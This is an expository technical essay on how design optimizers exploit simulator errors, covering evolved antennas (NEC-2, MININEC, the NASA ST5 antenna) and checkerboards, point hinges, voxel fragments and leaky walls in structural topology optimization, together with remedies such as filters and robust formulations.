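Cebik considers the NEC-2 figures clearly more reliable. The two programs agree well at heights of a quarter wavelength and above, so anyone who checked MININEC there would have good reason to trust it. But a search for the highest gain in MININEC would choose the lowest height, which is the worst of the six according to NEC-2. The antenna would send less than a sixth of the power that MININEC predicted.

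### Too much gain

Linden evolved antennas with NEC-2 for his doctorate at MIT. In one experiment, the goal was an antenna with a beam about 60° wide to feed the reflector of the Arecibo radio telescope. Each design was a branching tree of short wires, each 0.075 wavelengths long, that could grow in almost any direction. Two of the resulting antennas looked like tangles of wire but had smooth, regular beams and a maximum gain of about 20 dBi.

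Linden writes that this gain was "in all likelihood false". The wires almost certainly touched in places other than the ends of segments, which NEC-2 can't handle. The width of the beam also makes the figure implausible. By a common rule of thumb, the gain of a lossless antenna is roughly 41,000 divided by the product of the beam's width and height in degrees. If the beam was 60° across in both directions, the gain would be about 11, or 10.6 dBi. A gain of 20 dBi is about nine times as much.

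Linden adds that the shape of the pattern is usually still correct despite such errors. It can be correct because it depends only on how the radiated power is divided between directions, whereas gain also depends on the input power. If the solver underestimates the input power, it overestimates the gain by the same factor in every direction. An engineer can detect this by averaging the gain over all directions. The average can't exceed 1, or 0 dBi, because an antenna has no power source of its own.

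It isn't clear how much the error contributed to the selection of the two antennas. Linden lists the goals as beam width, weak side lobes (unwanted beams in other directions) and linear polarization, and an error that multiplies all the gains equally might not have affected these much.

In his thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Pitzer reported a more extreme figure from a search that did reward gain. He used NEC-4 to improve a Yagi, an antenna with a row of parallel rods, once common on roofs. Jason Lohn's group at NASA had evolved a Yagi with a gain of 10.51 dB at 251 MHz. Pitzer's best design, with up to 14 rods and only 1.68 metres long, reached 53.00 dB in the simulation.

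Pitzer describes this as more than 500% of the earlier gain, but decibels are logarithmic, and the real ratio is almost 18,000. An antenna with a gain of 53 dB sends about 200,000 times as much power in its strongest direction as one that radiates equally in all directions. At this wavelength, even a perfect dish would have to be about 170 metres across to do that. The result is almost certainly a numerical error, though Pitzer treats it as a real improvement and as evidence that the method works. He had required the rods to be at least 0.05 wavelengths apart, so if close spacing caused the error, the limit was too small. The thesis gives no measurements of a built antenna, which would have shown whether the gain was real.

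First-hand reports of such errors are rare. Linden's experiment is the only clear case here, and Pitzer's Yagi is probably a second. Warnings are more common. Linden cautions that a genetic algorithm can easily break a solver's assumptions and produce designs that "simulate well but are not physically feasible". The NEC-2 guide, the Livermore manual and Cebik's article warn about the solver in general but don't describe an evolved antenna that exploited it.

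Designers have also taken precautions against simulator errors. In another of Linden's experiments, the program would not draw any wire that crossed an earlier one. He explains that crossings could make NEC-2 report either no gain or far too much. The rule applied to flat antennas, where an unwanted crossing is easy to detect. In three dimensions, wires can come too close without crossing, and Cebik recommends keeping them several diameters apart.

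Linden also argues that a solver needn't be very accurate, because the algorithm only has to rank the candidates correctly. This is true if the errors are similar for all of them. A solver that overstates every gain by 2 dB still ranks them correctly. But MININEC's error grew from zero at a quarter of a wavelength above the ground to 8.2 dB near the ground, which reversed the ranking.

### Antennas that worked when built

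Linden also built and measured several of his antennas, and they generally performed as NEC-2 had predicted. His evolved Yagis had about 1 dB more gain than conventional ones, both in simulation and on an outdoor test range, which is a much more plausible improvement than Pitzer's 42 dB. The algorithm could change only the lengths and spacing of the rods in a familiar layout, so the wires never crossed or met at sharp angles.

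*Helical Antenna Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms* describes a project at Virginia Tech in which a genetic algorithm shaped the surface around which a spiral of wire was wound, and the NEC-2 simulator scored the result. The new design was half the size of a conventional helix, with nearly the same gain and bandwidth. The researchers built one with 12 turns, and its measured radiation patterns agreed very well with the simulation.

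Linden's best-known design gave the algorithm more freedom. The antenna consisted of seven straight wires joined end to end, and the algorithm chose the position of each joint within a cube half a wavelength wide. The antenna was meant to cover the whole sky evenly with circularly polarized waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. The winning design was an unconventional, crooked wire less than 9 centimetres high.

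The simulation predicted that the antenna's signal would vary by about 1 dB across the sky above 10° elevation, but Linden measured a variation of about 5 dB. NEC-2 modelled the wire correctly, but the simulation placed the antenna on an infinite metal sheet, while the real one stood on a sheet 1.2 metres square, whose edges reflected some of the waves. When Linden simulated the real sheet, the simulated peaks and dips appeared in the right places but were somewhat too large.

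He had known about this simplification, but the accurate simulation took more than 24 hours, compared with a few seconds for an infinite sheet. A typical run needed about 3,750 simulations, which would have taken over ten years with the accurate model. So he used the simple model for the search and the accurate one only to check the winner. This is a sensible compromise if the simple model's errors don't vary much between candidates. Otherwise the search may discard the antenna that would have performed best on the real sheet.

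An antenna's design may also have to account for its surroundings. A satellite's body reflects radio waves much as Linden's metal sheet did, and he later evolved wire antennas with the satellite's structure included in the model. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, call this evolving an antenna "in situ" and note that it is very difficult for engineers to do by hand. Testing candidates on a real satellite would remove the solver's errors, but a design could then depend on that particular satellite or test chamber, as evolved circuits have depended on a particular chip or laboratory.

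### The Space Technology 5 antenna

Space Technology 5, or ST5, was a NASA mission to test new equipment on three very small satellites. Each was about half a metre across and needed two antennas to communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. The main requirements were:

- **Frequencies:** 8,470 MHz for transmitting and about 7,209 MHz for receiving.
- **Gain:** at least 0 dBic from 40° to 80° away from the antenna's axis, in every compass direction. The "c" means that the figure refers to circularly polarized waves.
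- **Reflected power:** a voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) below 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving. A ratio of 1 means that all the power from the cable enters the antenna. At 1.2 about 0.8% is reflected, and at 1.5 about 4%.
- **Size and mass:** no more than 15.24 centimetres high or wide, and under 165 grams.

The antenna was difficult to design because it had to combine a wide beam with operation at two well-separated frequencies. New Mexico State University had the contract to design it by conventional methods, while Lohn and colleagues worked independently on an evolved one.

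Two algorithms were used, and each evolved a single arm, which the computer copied three times at right angles to complete the antenna. In the simpler algorithm, a design was a list of 12 numbers that gave the positions of four joints. In the other, a design was a small program with two kinds of command. One drew a wire of a given length and thickness, and the other turned the drawing direction by a given angle about one of three axes. The program could branch, which made the wire branch too.

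The branching algorithm tried to minimize

F = VSWR score × gain score × outlier score

The VSWR score multiplied the ratios at the two frequencies, with an extra penalty for values above 1.15 for transmitting and 1.25 for receiving. Ratios below 1.1 counted as 1.1, so that the search would not pursue unnecessary improvements. The gain score started at 1 and, for each of about 800 directions, rose by 0.1 for every decibel the gain fell below 0.5 dBic. The outlier score also started at 1 and rose by 0.1 for every direction with a gain below 0.01 dBic.

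For example, suppose an antenna has ratios of 1.12 for transmitting and 1.30 for receiving. The receiving ratio exceeds its limit by 0.05, so a penalty of twice that amount is added, raising it to 1.40. The VSWR score is 1.12 × 1.40 = 1.57. If the gain is 0.3 dBic in ten directions and above 0.5 in all the others, the total shortfall is 2 decibels and the gain score is 1.2. No direction counts as an outlier, so F is 1.57 × 1.2 = 1.88. The best possible F is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

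Two features of the test made fragile designs less likely to be selected. The mission required a gain of only 0 dBic, but Lohn and colleagues set the target at 0.5 dBic to leave room for errors in the simulation. To imitate imperfect manufacturing, they also simulated each antenna several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, probably because making an antenna slightly too large has much the same effect as using a slightly shorter wavelength.

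The random changes could also eliminate a design that scored well only because of a solver error at one exact angle, but they could not protect against an error that affected all the slightly altered copies. One such error was possible here because the branching algorithm could join wires of different thickness at an angle. NEC-4, which Lohn and colleagues used, models such joints better than NEC-2 but still imperfectly. Cebik built a rectangular loop with thick horizontal bars and thin vertical wires, and found that it resonated at the intended frequency when the vertical wires were 33.75 inches long. NEC-4 had predicted 32.2 inches and NEC-2 had predicted 29.15.

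Lohn and colleagues ran the search with an infinite metal sheet under the antenna, as Linden had done, and then checked the results on a sheet the size and shape of the satellite's top. They built the best antenna from each algorithm. The one from the branching algorithm, ST5-3-10, was tested at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in a chamber lined with material that absorbs reflections. They report that it met all the performance requirements, but also that its measured VSWR, which indicates reflected power, was slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once this was corrected. The measurements therefore confirmed the gain, but compliance with the VSWR limits still rested partly on a prediction.

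The university's antenna, a helix of four wires, didn't strictly meet the original gain requirement either, but the mission's managers accepted it because it performed well at the angles they cared about most. The evolved antenna gave more even coverage and needed no separate circuit to match it to the cable or to produce circular polarization. It took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix, but its many bends made it slightly difficult to make by hand.

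NASA changed the mission's requirements while the first evolved antennas were going through tests for spaceflight, so ST5-3-10 never flew. The group kept most of its software and mainly rewrote the fitness functions. SpaceNews reports that the first design had taken about ten hours of computing and that the redesign took less than a month. The group built and tested prototypes of the new designs, and NASA approved one. It went into orbit on the ST5 satellites in 2006 and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

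## Why does structural optimization produce checkerboards?

First-hand reports of antennas that exploited a solver error are rare, but structural engineers repeatedly ran into one solver loophole. Their programs searched for the stiffest arrangement of a limited amount of material and often filled parts of the design with alternating solid and empty squares. The solver calculated that these checkerboards were very stiff, although real squares that touch only at their corners have almost no stiffness. By the mid-1990s, researchers had worked out exactly where the error came from.

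### A density for every square

Topology optimization computes where to place material in a given space to make the best structure under given loads. A common test problem is a beam that rests on supports at both ends and carries a load in the middle of its top edge. The engineer specifies the rectangle the beam must fit in, the supports, the load and the amount of material, for example enough to fill half the rectangle. The program determines how many holes the beam has, what shape they are and how the remaining parts connect.

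The solver uses the finite element method, which computes stress or other fields by dividing a body into small elements with simple assumed behaviour. Here the elements are usually squares, and each has a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The solver calculates how far the structure moves under the load. Multiplying each force by the distance its point of application moves, and adding up the results, gives the compliance, which is low for a stiff structure. The task is then to

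minimize compliance, with ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + … + ρ_N v_N ≤ V

where v is the volume of an element and V is the volume of material available.

A finished beam should contain only solid and empty elements. But 600 elements can be solid or empty in about 10¹⁸⁰ ways, and Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, note that methods for such all-or-nothing choices often fail on large problems. Most programs therefore allow intermediate densities, which appear grey in pictures of the design, but make them a poor use of material. They do this with a penalized stiffness law,

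E = ρ^p × E₀

where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material and p is greater than 1. With p = 3, a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but has only (1/2)³ = 1/8 of its stiffness. The method is known as SIMP, for "solid isotropic material with penalization", a name that the structural engineer Rozvany introduced in 1992.

### Why the power is usually 3

Papadopoulos (2022), in *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem*, calls p = 3 a typical "magic" choice that produces crisp designs. There is also a physical reason for it. According to Bendsøe (2003), in *Aspects of Topology Optimization and Bone-Remodelling Schemes*, 3 is the smallest power for which a real two-dimensional material could have the stiffness that the law gives grey elements. Even 3 is high enough only if the solid has a Poisson's ratio of 1/3, so that a bar stretched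 by 3% becomes 1% thinner.

The limit comes from the Hashin-Shtrikman bounds, which state how stiff a mixture of two materials can be if it is equally stiff in all directions. Ferrer (2019), in *SIMP-ALL*, gives the formulas for plane stress, the usual model of a thin sheet loaded along its surface. For a mixture of empty space and a solid with a Poisson's ratio of 1/3, they simplify to

E_max = ρ × E₀ / (3 − 2ρ)

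At a density of 0.9, the limit is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 of the solid's stiffness. The penalized law with p = 2 gives 0.81, which no such material can reach, while p = 3 gives 0.73, which is within the limit. Engineers had often called the law artificial, but Bendsøe and Sigmund (1999) derived conditions of this kind in *Material interpolation schemes in topology optimization* and showed that in many cases it describes materials that could exist.

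### A search that follows gradients

This kind of optimizer is not evolutionary. It works on a single design, without a population or random mutations, and calculates how much a little extra material in each element would reduce the compliance. Bendsøe describes a widely used rule for the next step:

new ρ = ρ × √(p × ρ^(p−1) × w / λ)

Here w is proportional to the energy that solid material would store per unit of volume if it deformed as the element does. The program adjusts λ, which is the same for all elements, until the total amount of material is right. Material therefore moves from elements where it adds little stiffness to elements where it adds more. In a typical program, no density can change by more than 20% in one step.

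Bourdin's *Filters in topology optimization* (2001) puts the usual number of steps at about 100 to 500. Each step needs one main finite element calculation, so a run takes a few hundred simulations, compared with the 250,000 tests in Thompson's tone experiment. Rozvany thought genetic algorithms needed too much computation to be practical for structures with 10,000 to a million elements.

### Forces at a shared corner

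In 1995, Díaz and Sigmund compared the calculated stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboard's stiffness was artificially high. Sigmund and Petersson recall that people once thought checkerboards were some kind of optimal fine structure, which was a reasonable guess because theory predicts that very fine patterns can be stiffer than coarse ones.

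The error occurs with the simplest square element, which has four nodes, one at each corner. The solver calculates how the nodes move and assumes the material between them follows smoothly, so every edge stays straight.

Suppose a large checkerboard of such elements stretches evenly from left to right, and each solid square carries a pull of 10 newtons across its left and right edges. The solver divides the pull on each edge equally between its two corners, so the square pulls each right-hand corner left with 5 newtons and each left-hand corner right with 5 newtons. Two solid squares meet diagonally at every corner. The corner is on the right of one square and the left of the other, so they pull it in opposite directions with 5 newtons each, and the forces cancel. Forces from vertical stretching and shear cancel in the same way, because the two squares always meet the corner from opposite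 sides.

The forces balance at every node, so the solver returns the evenly stretched grid as its solution. Half the squares carry the same stress as a solid sheet would, and the other half carry none. The solver therefore calculates the checkerboard's stiffness as exactly half that of the solid, in every direction.

| Region that is half full | Stiffness compared with the solid |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, as calculated with four-node elements | 1/2 |
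| Stiffest real material that is equally stiff in all directions | 1/4 |
| Even grey, with p = 3 | 1/8 |
| Real squares that touch only at their corners | almost 0 |

The second figure comes from Ferrer's formulas and applies to plane stress and a Poisson's ratio of 1/3. Parallel strips of solid material could also reach 1/2, but only along their length, and they would have no stiffness across their width. The solver gives the checkerboard a value of 1/2 in every direction.

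In real squares, the whole force would pass through a single point. The material around that point would deform severely and the squares would pull apart. A four-node element can't represent this, because its edges stay straight and it has no nodes near the corner that could move separately.

An engineer could expose the error by dividing each square of a finished checkerboard into many small elements. The material near the corners could then deform, and the calculated stiffness would fall. Rerunning the optimization on a finer grid would not help, because the program could produce a checkerboard of smaller squares, and the solver would again calculate its stiffness as half that of the solid.

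### How the pattern grows

A checkerboard doesn't have to appear all at once. Suppose the squares have alternating densities of ½ + d and ½ − d. The forces at the corners still cancel, so the calculated stiffness, as a fraction of the solid's, is the average for the two kinds of square:

½ × [(½ + d)³ + (½ − d)³] = 1/8 + (3/2) × d²

Even a slight alternation increases the stiffness without using more material. If the densities start at 0.60 and 0.40 and the whole region deforms evenly, Bendsøe's rule with the 20% limit gives the following steps.

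| Step | Denser squares | Lighter squares | Calculated stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

In a real beam the deformation varies from place to place, so checkerboards usually fill only parts of the design.

With p = 1, the calculated stiffness would be ½ for any value of d, so an even grey and a full checkerboard would score equally well. The penalty on grey elements, which is meant to produce designs that people can manufacture, breaks this tie in favour of the checkerboard and so rewards the solver error.

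Jog and Haber give a more general explanation in *Stability of finite element models for distributed-parameter optimization and topology design* (1994; journal article 1996). The program must find the densities and the movements of the nodes together. If the grid allows too much variation in density and too little in movement, element-sized patterns unrelated to the physics can appear. Similar patterns were already known in simulations of slow, viscous fluids, where the program calculates pressure and velocity together. Jog and Haber propose tests on small patches of elements to identify unsuitable combinations before anyone uses them to optimize a structure.

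### More nodes in each element

The most direct remedy is to use elements that can deform in more ways. An eight-node square has a node at each corner and one in the middle of each edge. When the stress is uniform, the middle node takes two thirds of the force on the edge and each corner takes one sixth. The forces at the corners of a checkerboard still balance, but each middle node has a solid square on one side and an empty one on the other, so nothing opposes the force on it. The node moves, the edge bends, and the calculated stiffness drops.

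The middle nodes increase computing time. A large grid has about one corner node per square, and the middle nodes add two more, so the number of unknown movements triples.

Eight-node elements also don't always prevent checkerboards under the penalized law. Sigmund and Petersson report that in one example from Díaz and Sigmund, these elements prevented them only when p was below 2.29. At that power, a half-dense element has about 20% of the solid's stiffness, so the eight-node checkerboard probably had a calculated stiffness of about 20% too. With the usual p = 3, a half-dense element has only 12.5% of the solid's stiffness, so the checkerboard is again calculated to be stiffer.

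Grouping neighbouring four-node elements into patches takes less computation, but it weakens checkerboards without fully removing them. Sigmund and Petersson advise strongly against smoothing the final picture, which many commercial programs did automatically in 1998. Smoothing turns a checkerboard into a plausible grey area, which hides the problem from the engineer, but the stiffness figure still comes from the checkerboard.

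### Averaging over neighbours

Most programs instead use a filter, which averages values over neighbouring elements. The weight of each neighbour is

H = r − distance

where r is the filter radius, and elements further away than r have no weight. With a radius of 1.5 element widths, an element gives itself a weight of 1.5, each of the four neighbours beside it 0.5, and each of the four diagonal neighbours about 0.086.

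**Sensitivity filters** leave the densities alone and average the calculated benefit of adding material. Sigmund proposed this in 1994, and *Sequential topology optimization* (2026) still uses a version of it. For element k, the filtered benefit is

(sum of H × ρ × benefit over the neighbourhood) / (ρ_k × sum of H)

In the alternating pattern with densities of 0.60 and 0.40, the unfiltered benefits for the denser and lighter squares are in the ratio 1.08 to 0.48, so material moves to the denser squares and the pattern grows. Filtering changes these values to 0.68 and 1.07, so material moves to the lighter squares instead. The pattern then fades, with densities of about 0.55 and 0.45 after one step.

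This filter is easy to program and takes little extra time, but the optimizer no longer follows the true slope of the compliance. Sigmund and Petersson call the filter purely heuristic and warn that such methods may just produce "pictures that people want to see", without anyone knowing which mathematical problem the pictures solve. Papadopoulos notes that later work has interpreted the filter mathematically under suitable conditions.

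**Density filters** average the densities themselves before the solver calculates the stiffness. With the same weights, a solid square in a full checkerboard gets a filtered density of 0.48 and an empty one gets 0.52. The calculated stiffness drops from 1/2 to just over 1/8, almost the same as that of a uniform grey, so the checkerboard loses its advantage.

The disadvantage is that genuine edges become blurred too. At a straight boundary between solid and empty regions, the nearest elements on either side get densities of about 0.83 and 0.17. *Design of a specimen to train path-dependent deep learning material models* (2025) corrects this with a projection that pushes each filtered density towards 0 or 1:

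final ρ = [tanh(βη) + tanh(β(ρ − η))] / [tanh(βη) + tanh(β(1 − η))]

Here η is the threshold and β sets how steep the projection is. With η = 0.5 and β = 8, the two densities at the boundary become 0.995 and 0.005. Programs usually start with a gentle projection and gradually make it steeper, which adds another setting to adjust. *Multi-Material Topology Optimization for Targeted Structural Dynamic Vibration Attenuation* (2026) also combines a density filter with this type of projection.

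Bourdin tested a density filter on half of a symmetrical beam, using two filter radii and several grids.

| Grid | Filter radius, as a share of the half-beam's length | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 20 | 1.5% | 223.42 |
| 90 × 30 | 1.5% | 232.32 |
| 150 × 50 | 1.5% | 232.52 |
| 195 × 65 | 1.5% | 224.49 |
| 60 × 20 | 5% | 309.10 |
| 90 × 30 | 5% | 283.52 |
| 150 × 50 | 5% | 281.65 |

In the first row, the radius was smaller than one element, so the filter had no effect and checkerboards formed. The design appeared about 4% stiffer than the next one, but Bourdin attributes this to the artificial stiffness of the checkerboards and rejects the figure. The 195 × 65 grid reached nearly the same compliance with a working filter, so an engineer could not have identified the false result from the numbers alone, though the checkerboard was obvious in the picture.

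The table also shows that, on the 150 × 50 grid, increasing the filter radius from 1.5% to 5% raised the compliance by 21%. The wider filter rules out fine details that would have made the beam stiffer.

### Finer grids, finer structures

Engineers often encounter checkerboards together with mesh dependence, in which a finer grid produces a different structure rather than a sharper version of the same one. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam optimized with 600 elements and again with 5,400, and the second design is much more detailed.

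Mesh dependence comes from the optimization problem itself, not from a solver error. Replacing a few large holes with many small ones, while keeping the amount of material the same, generally makes a structure stiffer. There is usually a better design with more and smaller holes, so the problem as posed has no best solution, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. A coarse grid hides this because no hole can be smaller than an element, but a finer grid lets the optimizer make smaller holes.

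According to the elastic theory behind the solver, these fine structures would be stiffer. They are unsuitable because nobody can manufacture endlessly thin bars, and the problem does not require that the design can be manufactured. Mesh dependence resembles the evolved lens that was 20 metres thick in this respect. A checkerboard, by contrast, would not be stiff even if it were made perfectly.

Checkerboards and mesh dependence also need different remedies. Papadopoulos explains that a suitable choice of elements can prevent checkerboards, but the bars still become thinner each time the engineer refines the grid. A filter that covers only an element's immediate neighbours has the same limitation, because it shrinks with the elements. To prevent mesh dependence, the engineer has to set the filter's radius as a fixed physical length. For example, a radius of 15 millimetres spans 1.5 elements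 on a 10-millimetre grid and 7.5 elements on a 2-millimetre grid.

Sometimes a finer structure is no better than a coarser one. For a part pulled in one direction, several thin bars are as stiff as one thick bar with the same total width. No numerical method can identify the better design here, although an engineer may prefer the thick bar because it is easier to make.

### Setting a smallest size

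A filter with a fixed radius also roughly limits how thin a bar can be. *STORX* (2026), free software for teaching structural optimization, includes a minimum feature size among its manufacturing constraints. Other methods limit fine detail more directly.

Perimeter control limits the total length of all edges, including those of holes. On a 60 × 20 grid, a full checkerboard has 600 solid squares with four exposed edges each, or 2,400 edge lengths. A single solid block with the same amount of material could have as few as 100. A limit well below 2,400 rules out large checkerboards, and mathematicians have proved that the optimization problem has a solution when the perimeter is limited.

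But the engineer has to find a suitable perimeter limit by trial and error, and if it is too strict, no design satisfies it. The method can also leave a few very thin bars, since it restricts only the total perimeter. The usual way of measuring perimeter on a square grid follows the jagged outline of diagonal edges. This overestimates the length of a 45° edge by about 41%, so the optimizer favours edges parallel to the grid.

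Limiting how quickly density can change across the structure works everywhere in it and prevents bars from becoming too thin. Petersson and Sigmund proved that, with this limit, checkerboards become as weak as desired if the grid is fine enough. However, the limit can add as many as two constraints per element, or 10,800 for a grid of 5,400 elements, and Sigmund and Petersson considered it too slow for practical design.

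Another approach is to allow fine composites in the design. The problem then has a best solution, but that solution usually contains large areas of perforated material that are hard to manufacture.

Bourdin proved that a density filter with a fixed radius also guarantees that a best design exists, and that designs calculated on ever finer grids approach a solution. Papadopoulos strengthened this result, showing that every isolated optimum has a sequence of finite element designs that approach it. The proofs do not guarantee that a program will find the best design, because the penalized problem has many local optima, which are designs that no small change would improve. Sigmund and Petersson warn that slightly different settings can produce a drastically different structure.

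## Which other numerical errors do optimized designs exploit?

When the goal is a part that moves, an optimizer can also exploit squares that touch only at a corner. The solver lets the squares turn about the shared corner without resistance, so the search tends to produce hinges that nobody could make. Other approximations have rewarded loose fragments of material, or could reward channels with leaking walls. Some errors instead give good designs a bad score.

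### Hinges at a single point

A compliant mechanism is one piece of material that moves by bending, like plastic tweezers. They suit machines smaller than a millimetre, where ordinary hinges are hard to make. A topology optimization program designs such a mechanism by maximizing the force or movement at one place for a given push at another.

Optimized designs often contain solid regions that meet only at a corner. With four-node elements, the two squares at that corner share a node. They can't separate, but either can rotate about the node without deforming. In the solver, the corner therefore acts as a perfect hinge that transmits the whole force and turns without resistance.

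A real joint needs some width. If a short neck has width h, length L and thickness b, simple beam theory gives

stress from turning through an angle θ = E × h × θ / (2L)

largest pull = (stress at which the material yields) × b × h

The table shows the results of these formulas for a nylon neck 1 millimetre long and 10 millimetres thick that turns through 0.1 radians, or about 6°. The nylon has a stiffness of 3,000 N/mm² and yields at 100 N/mm².

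| Joint | Stress from turning (N/mm²) | Largest pull without turning |
|---|---|---|
| Neck 0.2 mm wide | 30 | 200 N |
| Neck 0.5 mm wide | 75 | 500 N |
| Neck 1.0 mm wide | 150, so it yields | 1,000 N |
| Shared node in the solver | 0 | no limit |

A designer has to trade strength against flexibility, but the shared node appears to offer both.

In *Sparse monolithic compliant mechanisms using continuum structural topology optimization*, Rahmatalla and Swan (2005) call these points "de facto hinges" and attribute them to the finite element method and how engineers pose the problem. Their example is a force inverter, a mechanism whose output moves opposite to the push. Hinges appear along the path of the force, and the material between them hardly bends.

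In *On the Design of Compliant Mechanisms Using Topology Optimization*, Sigmund (1997) had already warned that his elements could not model such hinges correctly. He optimized a crunching tool under various limits on how far its input could move. With the strictest limit, the tool had wide members and its output force was 0.99 times the input force. With the loosest limit, the output force was 8.5 times the input force, but the force passed through narrow, hinge-like regions and the maximum stress was higher.

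These hinges can still show good places for joints, but a person has to recognize them and design real ones. For a hand tool, Sigmund redrew the narrow regions as half circles and replaced some joints that would always be under compression with ordinary loose ones. He then cut the tool out of nylon, and it behaved as predicted.

Rahmatalla and Swan review several attempts to prevent the hinges automatically. Limiting the distortion energy around the hinges failed, while limiting how far neighbouring material could rotate had some success. Their own method attaches stiff imaginary springs to the input and output during the optimization. As the springs become stiffer, the material becomes more continuous until the hinges disappear. The engineer then removes the springs and adjusts the amount of material until the mechanism is flexible enough.

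This tendency persists in recent work. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) adds a small penalty on compliance when designing a gripper, because the structure would otherwise tend to develop thin hinges that imitate point contact.

### Thinner and thicker copies

A more general remedy is to score slightly thinned and thickened copies of each design along with the design itself. *Topology Optimization and 3D printing of Large Deformation Compliant Mechanisms* (2020) credits this robust method to Sigmund (2009) and to Wang and colleagues (2011). The program filters the densities once, then projects them towards 0 or 1 using three different thresholds. The higher the threshold, the less solid material remains.

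In one dimension, with a filter radius of 2.5 elements, a bar two elements wide has a filtered density of 0.62 in both elements and 0.31 just outside them. A bar four elements wide has a filtered density of 0.92 in its two middle elements, 0.69 in its two edge elements and 0.31 just outside.

| Width of the bar | Thinned copy (threshold 0.7) | Intended design (0.5) | Thickened copy (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
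| 2 elements | 0, so the bar is cut | 2 | 4 |
| 4 elements | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The program then improves the worst of the three scores, as in worst-case scoring of circuits. A mechanism that relies on a very thin joint falls apart in the thinned copy and transmits no movement, so its worst score is very poor. The solver would still treat a shared node as a perfect hinge, but a design can no longer score well by depending on one.

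The copies also represent manufacturing errors, such as acid etching away too much material. *Topological synthesis of fluidic pressure-actuated robust compliant mechanisms* (2021) notes that this interpretation assumes the same error everywhere on the part. Three copies usually require three simulations per step, but a program that maximizes stiffness needs to simulate only the thinned copy, because it is always the least stiff, according to *Imposing minimum and maximum member size, minimum cavity size* (2020). For a force inverter, either the thinned or the thickened copy may perform worst.

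In *An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization in single precision*, Pedrini, Andrade and Ferro (2026) measured how much the method helps. They optimized a force inverter with and without it, then thinned both results by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Grid | Movement lost by the ordinary inverter | Movement lost by the robust inverter |
|---|---|---|
| 96 × 48 × 48 elements | 24% | 0.5% |
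| 256 × 128 × 128 elements | 98% | 1.7% |

The robust inverter kept at least 89% of its movement at a threshold of 0.8, beyond the range used in its optimization. This protection can reduce performance somewhat. In a beam that Pedrini and colleagues optimized for stiffness, the robust version had 6.3% more compliance than the ordinary one on the finer grid, but 31% less after thinning. All these figures come from simulations that assume small movements.

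### Loose pieces inside an element

Another artifact forms inside elements, whereas checkerboards and point hinges form between them. Some programs save computing time by describing the material on a finer grid than the one they use to calculate movement, so each large element contains many small squares, or voxels, with their own densities.

Gupta, Langelaar and van Keulen (2018), in *QR-patterns*, optimized a beam fixed at one end, using 20 × 10 elements with 4 × 4 voxels in each. The resulting design had scattered fragments that resembled a QR code. Many fragments were disconnected from the rest, yet the solver calculated that the beam was very stiff. When they reanalyzed the design with a separate element for every voxel, the original compliance was 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the new value, so the solver had overestimated the stiffness by a factor of almost three million.

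The cause is the way an element describes movement. It uses a smooth polynomial, which can't follow a sudden jump where two pieces of material separate. In the simplest case, the polynomial is a straight line, so the whole element has to stretch evenly. Take a bar whose lower half is solid, with a stiffness of 1, and whose upper half is empty. Solvers give empty space a tiny stiffness to keep the equations solvable, here 10⁻⁹. For a pull along the bar,

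calculated stiffness = ½ × 1 + ½ × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.5

correct stiffness = 1 / (½ / 1 + ½ / 10⁻⁹) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

The two halves lie end to end, so the empty half should take up nearly all the stretching. The first line instead averages them as if they lay side by side, which makes the calculated figure 250 million times too high. Gupta and colleagues found errors of a factor of about 100 million in their own tests on single elements, even with polynomials of degree 6.

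Higher-degree polynomials help, but narrow gaps remain difficult. Degree 4 was enough when a gap filled 90% of an element, but even degree 12 was not enough when it filled 10%. The usual penalty on grey material worsens the problem, as it does for checkerboards. Without the penalty, degree-6 elements produced a grey beam and an accurate stiffness, but a penalty power of just 1.1 brought the fragments back.

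A wide enough filter removed them. With 8 × 8 voxels per element and degree 6, a filter radius of 2.6 voxels gave a calculated compliance 0.98 times the reference value, while a radius of 1.4 voxels left obvious fragments. But a filter also blurs the fine detail that the voxels were meant to provide. In one test with a fixed gap, a moderate filter increased the error because it narrowed the gap without closing it, which made the jump harder to represent with the polynomial.

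Gupta, van Keulen and Langelaar (2018), in *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi-resolution topology optimization*, instead use higher-degree polynomials only in the elements that need them. After each round of optimization, the program recalculates every element separately with a polynomial one degree higher. If an element's strain energy changes a lot, the original polynomial was probably too simple, and the program raises the degree there. This suppressed the fragments without a large filter, and some runs were up to ten times as fast as runs that used the same fine description everywhere.

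An element can also resolve only a limited amount of detail. *Bounds for decoupled design and analysis discretizations in topology optimization*, by Gupta, van der Veen and colleagues, shows that beyond a certain number of densities per element, the analysis gives the same result for some different arrangements of material. The later work on adaptive elements uses the rule that the number of densities influencing an element should not exceed the number of ways it can deform. A four-node square has eight possible node movements, but three combinations of these only shift or rotate it. It therefore has five ways to deform and should have at most five densities.

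A related method, in which particles carry the material across a background grid, has the same problem. *Lagrangian-Eulerian Multi-Density Topology Optimization with the Material Point Method* (2020) describes isolated pieces that the grid falsely connects. Its program keeps only the largest connected piece during optimization, but false connections can remain where two parts of that piece come close together.

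### Walls that let fluid through

Programs that design pipes and cooling channels need a way to turn fluid into solid gradually. They usually calculate flow everywhere, including inside the walls, and add a resisting force there:

force = −α × velocity

*A detailed introduction to density-based topology optimisation of fluid flow problems* (2022) explains that α should be zero in the fluid and infinite in the solid. A computer needs a finite value, so some fluid seeps through the walls.

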